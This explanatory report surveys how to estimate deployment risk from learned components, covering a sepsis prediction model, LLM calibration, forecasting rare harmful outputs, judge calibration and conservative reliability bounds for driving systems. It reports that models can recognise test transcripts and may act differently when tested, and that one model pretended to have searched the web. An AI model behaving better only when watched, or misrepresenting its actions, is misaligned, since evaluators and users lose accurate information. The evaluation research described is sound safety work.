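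*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because the results varied this much, a good result at one hospital was weak evidence that the model would perform well at another.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It can be tuned on each hospital's past patients, and its training uses a clinical definition of sepsis based on infection and organ damage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. They set the alert threshold at each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

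| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | AUROC | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% detection rate, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as an input may have hurt the old version's performance. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those prescriptions is poor at catching infections the doctors have missed.

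But a given score still means different things at different hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Differences in sepsis rates cannot explain this. If only the rate differed, the same symptoms would produce a lower score where sepsis is rarer, so the threshold would be lower too. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, yet its threshold was two and a half times as high. Correcting the scores for each hospital's sepsis rate would therefore not have made them interchangeable.

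The scores also cannot be read as percentage chances of sepsis. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. At Emory, only 14% of the scores above the threshold of 37 came from patients who went on to develop sepsis during their stay. If the scores were calibrated probabilities of that event, the share would be at least 37%. At MetroHealth the share was 24%, but calibrated scores would have given at least 35%. The shortfall was small at the other two sites.

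The share also depends on the time window. Only 4% of Emory's high scores came within four hours before sepsis began, compared with 14% for the whole stay. Counting each patient once, at the first alert, gives the 25% in the table. To calculate the risk of untreated sepsis, a hospital would first have to decide which of these events it meant.

At Epic's recommendation, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count was not yet available. At Michigan, this excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases from the test, because those patients met the definition of sepsis before the model had a valid score. If these cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there, not 60%. They may have been easy for doctors to recognise, but a risk calculation that relies on the model's alerts still has to include them.

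Neither the 2021 nor the 2026 study reports a composed estimate of the risk to patients from the hospital's whole process, including the doctors' response to alerts. The hospitals used the scores only to trigger alerts, and each could choose its alert threshold from its own records. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

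## Can a language model's own probabilities be used to estimate deployment risk?

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities determine how often the model will produce a given text, but not how likely that text is to be true or harmful. To estimate that likelihood, analysts usually prompt the model to state its confidence, or have a second model, called a judge, score the output.

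| Number | What it is meant to be a probability of | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability assigned to a text | The model writes exactly this text in reply to this query | The sampling settings must match those in use |
| Stated confidence, such as "90% sure" | The answer is correct | The model's statements must be calibrated |
| Judge's score | An existing output is harmful, or correct | The judge must be calibrated on outputs of this kind |

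The probability of a whole text is a product:

P(text | query) = P(token 1 | query) × P(token 2 | query, token 1) × ...

This product needs no independence assumption, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier tokens. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.9 each, the model writes that exact text about 35% of the time.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103.

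The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. A model with that accuracy that always stated 82.7% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would still score 0.143.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in 11 slightly older models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on harder questions, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, and underconfident on easier science questions. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would therefore make some estimates worse.

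Stated confidence is also too coarse to estimate the probability of rare failures. If a model answers in whole percentages, the smallest nonzero failure probability it can express is 1 in 100.

### What later training does to calibration

Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

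Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested both kinds of model in over 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Nearly all the base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

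The proposed explanation is that base training penalises miscalibration. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers doesn't have the same effect, and many of the models with later training were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning could also cause miscalibration. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

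Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration on the task it trains. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, then measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence:

| Training | ECE on the trained task | Average ECE on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
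| Reward for correct answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward in the last row is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 0.3, and −0.27 if it states 0.9. With a reward for correctness alone, it would earn 0.3 either way. The calibration reward cost almost no accuracy, but an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still far too large for a risk calculation.

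*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also blames how developers test models, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Later training damages some measures of confidence more than others. Earlier research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that in instruction-tuned models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' own probabilities.

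### Estimating rare behaviour before it happens

Miscalibration does not matter if the question is what the model will write. Whatever its training, a model that gives a harmful reply a probability of 1 in 10,000 will write it about once in 10,000 attempts. Here the model's number really is the frequency that a risk calculation needs. The difficulty is that many different texts can show the same behaviour:

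P(behaviour | query) = sum of P(text | query) over all texts that show the behaviour

Nobody can list all those texts, so researchers have to estimate the sum. They also have to average it over users' queries.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem. The small models it tested always chose the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the inputs, which were generated from exact rules. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a given token, for tokens that appeared on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, and its estimates were checked against the token's frequency across about 4.3 billion random inputs.

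Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives each one less weight to correct for the biased sampling. The other approach fits a distribution to values inside the network and extrapolates from it. One version splits each set of internal values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Recombining them is valid only if the two parts are independent.

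Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero, which would remove the failure from a fault tree. They also report that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Their alternative splits a rare event into more common stages, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes, for example, six successive stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. This method often had the lowest error when underestimates and overestimates counted equally, but the recombination method could have lower error when underestimates counted much more.

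### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the idea to full-size models. For each test query, they calculate the probability that the model shows the behaviour, even if it has never done so. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they study how that maximum grows as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p to a score

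ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the line to larger n estimates the score of the worst query in a larger set.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast assumes it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. This gives a probability of 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

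The chance of at least one bad output among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

If the system makes a fresh random draw for each reply, the replies are independent once the queries are fixed, so the probabilities of no failure on each query can be multiplied. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority of very large errors must account for much of that average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When the method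 used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad output, it was off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes other ways of saying the same thing. A smaller test based on sampled replies had an average error of only a factor of 1.5, but its probabilities were also higher, which leaves less room for large errors when error is measured as a factor.

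A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 can still be acceptable when the alternative is counting failures, because a thousand queries without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most about three powers of ten, which is the distance from 1,000 queries to a million, and popular systems answer billions a day. They expect the trend to continue to that scale, but testing this directly would be prohibitively expensive.

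### The same request in other words

The forecasts need a probability for each test query, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to estimate it. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model and correct the count:

estimate = average of [P(reply | original model) / P(reply | altered model)] × h

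where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting. Probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 needed only 500 samples, which would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time if they came from the original model.

The estimates showed that checking a single reply per request can miss most of the requests a model would answer harmfully if sampled many times. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave its most probable reply. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

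Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 5 in a trillion. An ordinary rewording, not meant to trick the model, raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise probability for one query is therefore weak evidence of the risk from users who want the same thing but word it differently.

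Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the wordings at random, and each request had 25, so almost every request must have appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

### Which queries will users send?

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. If the chance of a harmful reply is 1 in 10 million for ordinary queries, but 1 in 1,000 for the 1% of queries that come from people trying to get around the safeguards, the average is about 1 in 100,000. A test set without that 1% would give a figure a hundred times too low, even if the probability for each query were exact. Deliberately searching for failures doesn't solve this because, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*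 (2026) points out, it can show where a model fails but not how often.

One response is to use real queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations, and used a judge to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the count in real use. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

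That correlation partly reflects how much the rates differ between kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. But the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Its worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

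The worst errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in the conversations. This is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

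Real conversations have another advantage over conventional tests, which models can often recognise. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its output probabilities on that test will be wrong for actual use, even though they are exact for the test itself.

### What a judge's score adds

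All these estimates depend on a judge to decide which outputs count as harmful. Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 101 per 100,000, roughly 100 times the true rate.

The judge's score also needs calibration before it can be used as a probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that judges are badly overconfident when their scores come from their token probabilities. Reward models, another common type of judge, give scores that are comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

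*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests whether engineers can correct a judge's scores on one kind of task and use the correction on another. It covers 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarising and programming, for a total of 1,176 transfers. The table shows the main 448, which used eight small judges:

| Correction | Transfers that made the scores worse | ECE on the new task |
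|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the old task | 34% | 0.371 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the old task | 13% | 0.281 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 9% | 0.254 |

Correcting the scores with 16 labels from the new task helped more than any correction borrowed from a single old task, but still left them off by about 25 percentage points on average. Each transfer was tested on only 24 items, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading commercial model in the study, started with better scores. Platt scaling from an old task made its scores worse on average, while fitting it on 16 new labels improved them.

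The difference between the two tasks in the share of correct answers was only weakly correlated with harm from the transfer (0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero), and the correlation almost vanished when a different model wrote the answers. The difference is a poor guide because scores can lose their calibration even when the share of correct answers stays the same. For example, suppose a judge gives half of all answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75, and the scores are calibrated. On another task with the same split of scores, the low-scored answers could be right 75% of the time and the high-scored ones 25%. Half the answers are correct on both tasks, but on the second, each score is 0.5 away from the share of correct answers at that score.

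### Language models in place of experts

Some risk models need probabilities for events with little or no track record, and analysts have begun to ask language models for them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and has assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and severity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quantifies the risk of nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts and language models simulating experts both used AI benchmark scores to estimate inputs such as the chance that an attack succeeds. Agreement between the two groups would be weak evidence that either is right, because both may rely on the same published reports.

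A better test is to ask for probabilities whose true values are known. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close. They used American life tables to find the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across all the questions, models that reason before answering were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

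If an attack needed three steps and a model overstated the chance of each by a factor of 3.6, the product would be about 45 times too high. The models underestimated easy cases, so errors in a longer chain might partly cancel, but an analyst couldn't count on that. Asking ten simulated experts wouldn't help much either if they all ran on the same model and shared its errors.

There is little evidence that people would do better. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The comparison used only one person, and answering questions with definite answers is a different task from forecasting cyberattacks.

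### Twenty steps at 99%

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the chance of success is

0.99^20 = 0.82

An agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of its chance of getting a step right. Suppose an agent states 99% confidence at each of 20 independent steps but is right only 90% of the time, which matches the average nine-point gap that Michael and colleagues found. Its chance of getting all 20 steps right is then about 12%.

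Even if the 0.99 success probability for each step is correct, the failure rate for 20-step tasks can be anywhere from 1% to 20%. It is 20% if no task contains more than one error. It is 1% if the agent misunderstands 1% of tasks from the start, gets every step of those wrong and makes no other errors. The steps form an OR gate, in which any one error makes the task fail, so the success rate is higher when errors cluster in the same tasks.

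Retries also raise it, provided that the agent notices its errors. Suppose it notices nine in ten and tries those steps once more:

| What happens on the second try | Failure per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No second try | 1% | 82% |
| It fails 1% of the time, like any other step | 0.109% | 98% |
| It fails 60% of the time, because the agent repeats its misunderstanding | 0.64% | 88% |

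A shared misunderstanding does the most damage when the agent checks its own work. If 1% of actions are harmful and an independent check misses 10% of those, harmful actions that get through make up 0.1% of all actions. A check that rests on the same misunderstanding as the action may miss all of them, leaving the rate at 1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it, which makes such misses more likely.

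Measuring these rates before release is difficult because an agent's steps depend on files and services that change as it works. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, another model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But each comparison covered only the final turn of a session, so the result doesn't show whether the simulation stays realistic when an early mistake changes the later steps.

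## How can the calculation be done when the conditions are not met?

Engineers can still estimate system risk when they cannot trust a component's scores or cannot show that its failures are independent of other components' failures. They replace each doubtful number with a limit that their evidence supports, and add terms for situations and mistakes that the calculation leaves out. This takes more test data, or more judgement, than multiplying scores, and usually gives a much higher risk estimate.

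### Upper limits on measured error

An uncertainty wrapper replaces a learned component's own confidence score with an upper limit on its measured error rate. It is based on a classification in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018), which gives three reasons an output may be wrong. The model may make errors even on good data, the input may be poor, or the component may be working outside the scope its developers trained and tested it for.

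*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how the wrapper handles these. One part uses factors such as rain or a dirty lens to sort cases into groups with different error rates, and gives an upper limit for each group at a chosen confidence level. Another part estimates how likely it is that the component has left its scope. Suppose the group for dry nights contains 3,000 labelled encounters and 3 missed pedestrians. The measured miss rate is 0.1%, but the 95% upper limit is 0.26%. If the engineer counts every output from outside the scope as wrong, then

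P(error) ≤ s + q − sq

where q is the limit for the group and s is the probability of being outside the scope. With s at 0.1%, the result is about 0.36%.

Grouping requires more data, because every group needs enough cases of its own. A group with 300 encounters and no misses gets an upper limit of 1% on its miss rate, and at 95% confidence about one limit in 20 will be too low. A decision tree also has hard boundaries, so slightly heavier rain can move a scene into another group and change its limit abruptly. Very fine groups can also make the required safety level inappropriately low, and Groß and colleagues quote a rule in the car safety standard ISO 26262 against describing driving situations in so much detail that this happens.

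Developers can also leave out the scope check. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) omits it for models that classify cells in blood samples, because all the samples came from the intended scope. This sets s to 0, which is reasonable in a study but not in a hospital that may change its equipment. A limit that is too low is the dangerous error, so *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) measures overconfidence separately from underconfidence.

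### From a limit to a single probability

A fault tree requires a single number for each basic event, and a limit stated with 95% confidence does not show how to account for the other 5%. British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure.

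Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall that people seemed at one stage to reason that they were fairly confident of the stronger figure and could therefore treat the weaker one as certain. They worked out when this is justified. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure probability is y with probability 1 − x, and the software always fails with probability x. The assessor can then safely use

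P(failure on the next demand) ≤ x + y − xy

To use a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in a fault tree, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too conservative to be useful on its own. A few successful tests greatly lower the figure the assessor must use, because they rule out software that always fails. An assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005 must use 0.0105 before testing, but can use 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure and 0.000504 after 1,000.

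The figure never drops below 0.0005, no matter how many tests succeed, unless the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. That may be plausible for a short program but not for a camera detector, since the National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect.

The general method is conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to a neural network's error rate. The assessor states only a few beliefs and reports the worst result across every prior (a full description of beliefs before the tests) that fits them.

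In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how much harder this caution makes it to meet a reliability goal when tests include failures, as they will for most learned components. The goal in the table is a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands without a failure. The uniform prior treats every failure probability as equally likely, and the conservative figures use only three facts about that prior.

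| Failures during testing | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

If the assessor states too few beliefs, a single failure makes the worst-case probability of future success zero, no matter how many other demands succeeded. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result, though it looks absurdly cautious, is informative because it means that nothing the assessor has stated rules out very unreliable software. They also acknowledge that for extremely low failure rates, the result depends heavily on the stated beliefs, and therefore on judgement.

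A worst-case method can still give an optimistic answer if its data lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, or 25 million hours of driving at ten decisions a second. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly a thousandth as many, even though having less information should call for more caution.

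These calculations assume that each decision succeeds or fails independently of the previous one. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about this assumption, the worst-case confidence first rose as the record without failures grew longer, then fell towards zero. A very long run of successes can also mean that conditions stayed easy.

### Doubt about independence

The simplest way to correct the calculation for an AND gate is to make no assumption about how the failures are related. Probability bounds analysis, which Scott Ferson helped to develop, calculates a lower and an upper limit on the probability at every gate. Suppose two detectors each miss between 500 and 2,000 pedestrians per million. If their misses are independent, between 0.25 and 4 per million are missed by both. Without the independence assumption, the range is 0 to 2,000 per million.

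Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, offer an approach between these extremes. They had talked to engineers licensing a protection system with two software channels, who planned to multiply failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 and hoped these figures were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody had checked whether the pessimism about each channel outweighed the optimism about the pair that came from multiplying.

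Their method makes the doubt explicit. Let d be the assessor's probability that the channels fail together more often than independence implies. In the worst case, they then fail together as often as the better channel fails, so

P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d) × p₁ × p₂ + d × p₁

where p₁ is the smaller failure probability. With two channels at 1 in 1,000 and a doubt of 10%, the result is about 101 per million instead of 1. Testing the complete system reduces it. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the figure falls to about 21 per million and the doubt to under 4%.

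The amount of testing needed depends strongly on the initial doubt. If the channels fail on 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands, supporting a claim of one system failure in a million demands takes 43,667 demands without a failure when the doubt is 10%, but only 1,055 when it is 1%. Littlewood and Povyakalo see a major difficulty in that an assessor may be unable to give a meaningful number for this doubt. For a camera and a second detector that face the same fog, a doubt of only 10% would be hard to defend across all weather, because varying difficulty alone makes failures coincide, but easier to defend within a single kind of weather.

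### Room for the unknown

None of these limits covers objects or conditions that nobody included in the model. Gansch and Adee add them as an explicit "unknown" state in a Bayesian network. In their example, 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. Among 10,000 objects, their probabilities imply these perception results:

| Actual object | Number | Car | Pedestrian | Car or pedestrian | Nothing |
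|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6,000 | 5,400 | 30 | 300 | 270 |
| Pedestrian | 3,000 | 15 | 2,700 | 150 | 135 |
| Unknown | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 700 |

Evidence theory lets the analysts assign probability to "car or pedestrian" when they cannot assign it to either answer alone, even though the classifier cannot give that combined answer. Ordinary probability theory would require them to divide this probability between the two answers. Leaving it undivided gives a range for the chance that the system recognises a pedestrian, which is at least 0.9 (the belief) and at most 0.95 (the plausibility).

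The extra state matters because the system detects nothing for about 11% of objects (last column), and nearly two-thirds of those are unknown objects, which are only a tenth of all objects. The exact share is uncertain because the published probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9, which leaves 100 of the 1,000 unaccounted for. The two kinds of gap also need different remedies. More testing would narrow the range for pedestrians, while unknown objects need a better study of the roads and an extension of the model.

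The tables grow quickly. A node that depends on five others, each with four states, needs a table with 1,024 rows. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues more broadly that methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, including those based on evidence theory, need reliable numbers as inputs, but that these numbers are uncertain and subjective.

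The 10% for unknown objects is such a number, and road records could supply a better one. If engineers review 30,000 encounters and find nothing they had not anticipated, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the share of unforeseen conditions. This bound holds only if the reviewers would recognise an unforeseen condition when they saw it.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

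The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argued in 2010 that a very small calculated risk can be less important than the chance of a flaw in the calculation. The flaw might be a wrong theory, an unsuitable model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm | sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm | flawed)

Suppose a calculation gives 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1% chance that it is flawed and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Then

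0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million, and the possible flaw accounts for ten of the eleven. The formula of Bishop and colleagues is the extreme case, in which being wrong means certain failure.

The 1% and the 1 in 1,000 are both judgements that critics can fairly question, but leaving the term out sets the chance of a flaw to zero, which is harder to defend. Weast's argument for separate sensor channels contained two arithmetic errors and a units error, and the published table for unknown objects has a row that does not add up to 1. An independent recalculation would catch errors like these, though it might repeat a wrong assumption.

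### The braking system reworked

The original calculation for the braking system multiplied two miss rates of 1 in 1,000 to get one failure per million encounters. For the corrected calculation, suppose that each detector missed 30 pedestrians in 30,000 test encounters on familiar roads, and that 3% of encounters in use happen in snow. Suppose also that in 300 snowy test encounters, the camera detector missed 30 pedestrians and the radar-and-lidar detector missed none. The corrected calculation assumes no reduction in risk from the monitor.

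On familiar roads, the 95% upper limit on each miss rate is 0.00136. In snow, the limits are 0.133 for the camera and 0.01 for the other detector. With snow as a separate branch and independent misses within each branch, the probability that both miss is

0.97 × 0.00136² + 0.03 × 0.133 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000042

The second repair allows a 10% chance in each branch that the independence assumption is wrong. The third assumes that unforeseen conditions occur in 1 in 10,000 encounters and that both detectors miss half the pedestrians in those encounters. The fourth adds a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed and the true figure is 1 in 1,000.

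| Repair | Failures per million, this repair alone | Failures per million, with all repairs above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Upper limits, with a branch for snow | 42 | 42 |
| Doubt about independence | 101 | 199 |
| Unforeseen conditions | 51 | 249 |
| Possible flaw in the calculation | 11 | 257 |

A fleet with 100,000 encounters a year would now plan for about 26 failures a year instead of one every ten years. Allowing for doubt about independence changes the result most, whether engineers apply that correction alone or with the others. The term for the chance that the calculation is flawed multiplies the original figure by eleven but raises the final figure by only 3%, so it matters most when the calculated risk is very small.

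Almost all of the increase from the first repair comes from snow, where 300 encounters without a miss cannot show that the radar and lidar detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians. This limit may seem harsh, because an assessor who considered every miss rate equally likely before those encounters would now expect a rate of 1 in 302, about a third of the limit.

Better data can replace the first two repairs. Suppose engineers test both detectors together and find no joint miss in 300,000 familiar encounters and 3,000 snowy ones. By the rule of three, the joint miss rates are at most 0.00001 and 0.001, so the overall rate is at most

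0.97 × 0.00001 + 0.03 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00004

With the last two repairs added, the total is about 99 per million, half of it from unforeseen conditions. More tests of known conditions would then do little good.

### Are the limits too wide to be useful?

If the engineers had stated no belief about independence, the test data would allow anything from 0 to about 1,600 joint misses per million, or 0 to 160 failures a year for the fleet. That range would be little help to a manager choosing between designs. Adding a third detector with the same limits would not lower the upper end, even though it would probably prevent some collisions. A regulator who accepted only worst-case figures might also block a system that was safer than the drivers it would replace.

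The usual reply is that a decision may not require a narrow range. If the permitted rate is 1 in 100, the upper end of the range is already low enough. If the permitted rate is 1 in 1,000,000, the tests have not shown that the system meets it, and the original multiplication only hid this. Wide limits also show which data to collect, as the joint tests did for the braking system.

This reply is convincing for safety claims, where the developer has the burden of proof. It is weaker for design choices, where a best estimate is often more useful than a limit. Engineers can calculate both, as long as they do not present the best estimate as proof of safety.

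### What standards and authorities ask for

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, not hazards from a camera that works as designed but cannot see through fog. Salako and Muhammad summarise two newer documents that address this second kind of hazard. ISO 21448 (2022) covers risks from functions that are inadequate without being broken. It calls for measures in design, verification and validation, and for further activities once the system is in use. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components and gives a framework for arguing that these components are safe.

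Older standards give little guidance on confidence. Bishop and colleagues found that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, set levels of failure probability without specifying how confident anyone had to be that a system met them. Littlewood and Povyakalo made a similar complaint about its 2010 edition. The British nuclear regulator's principles go further and require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software. A British study group discussed a rule that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, to match the existing rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted it by 2011.

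*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* reported in 2023 that the industry had not agreed on which methods were sufficient to evaluate a safety-critical machine-learning component. It recommended combining measurements with qualitative arguments and revising both after the system enters service.

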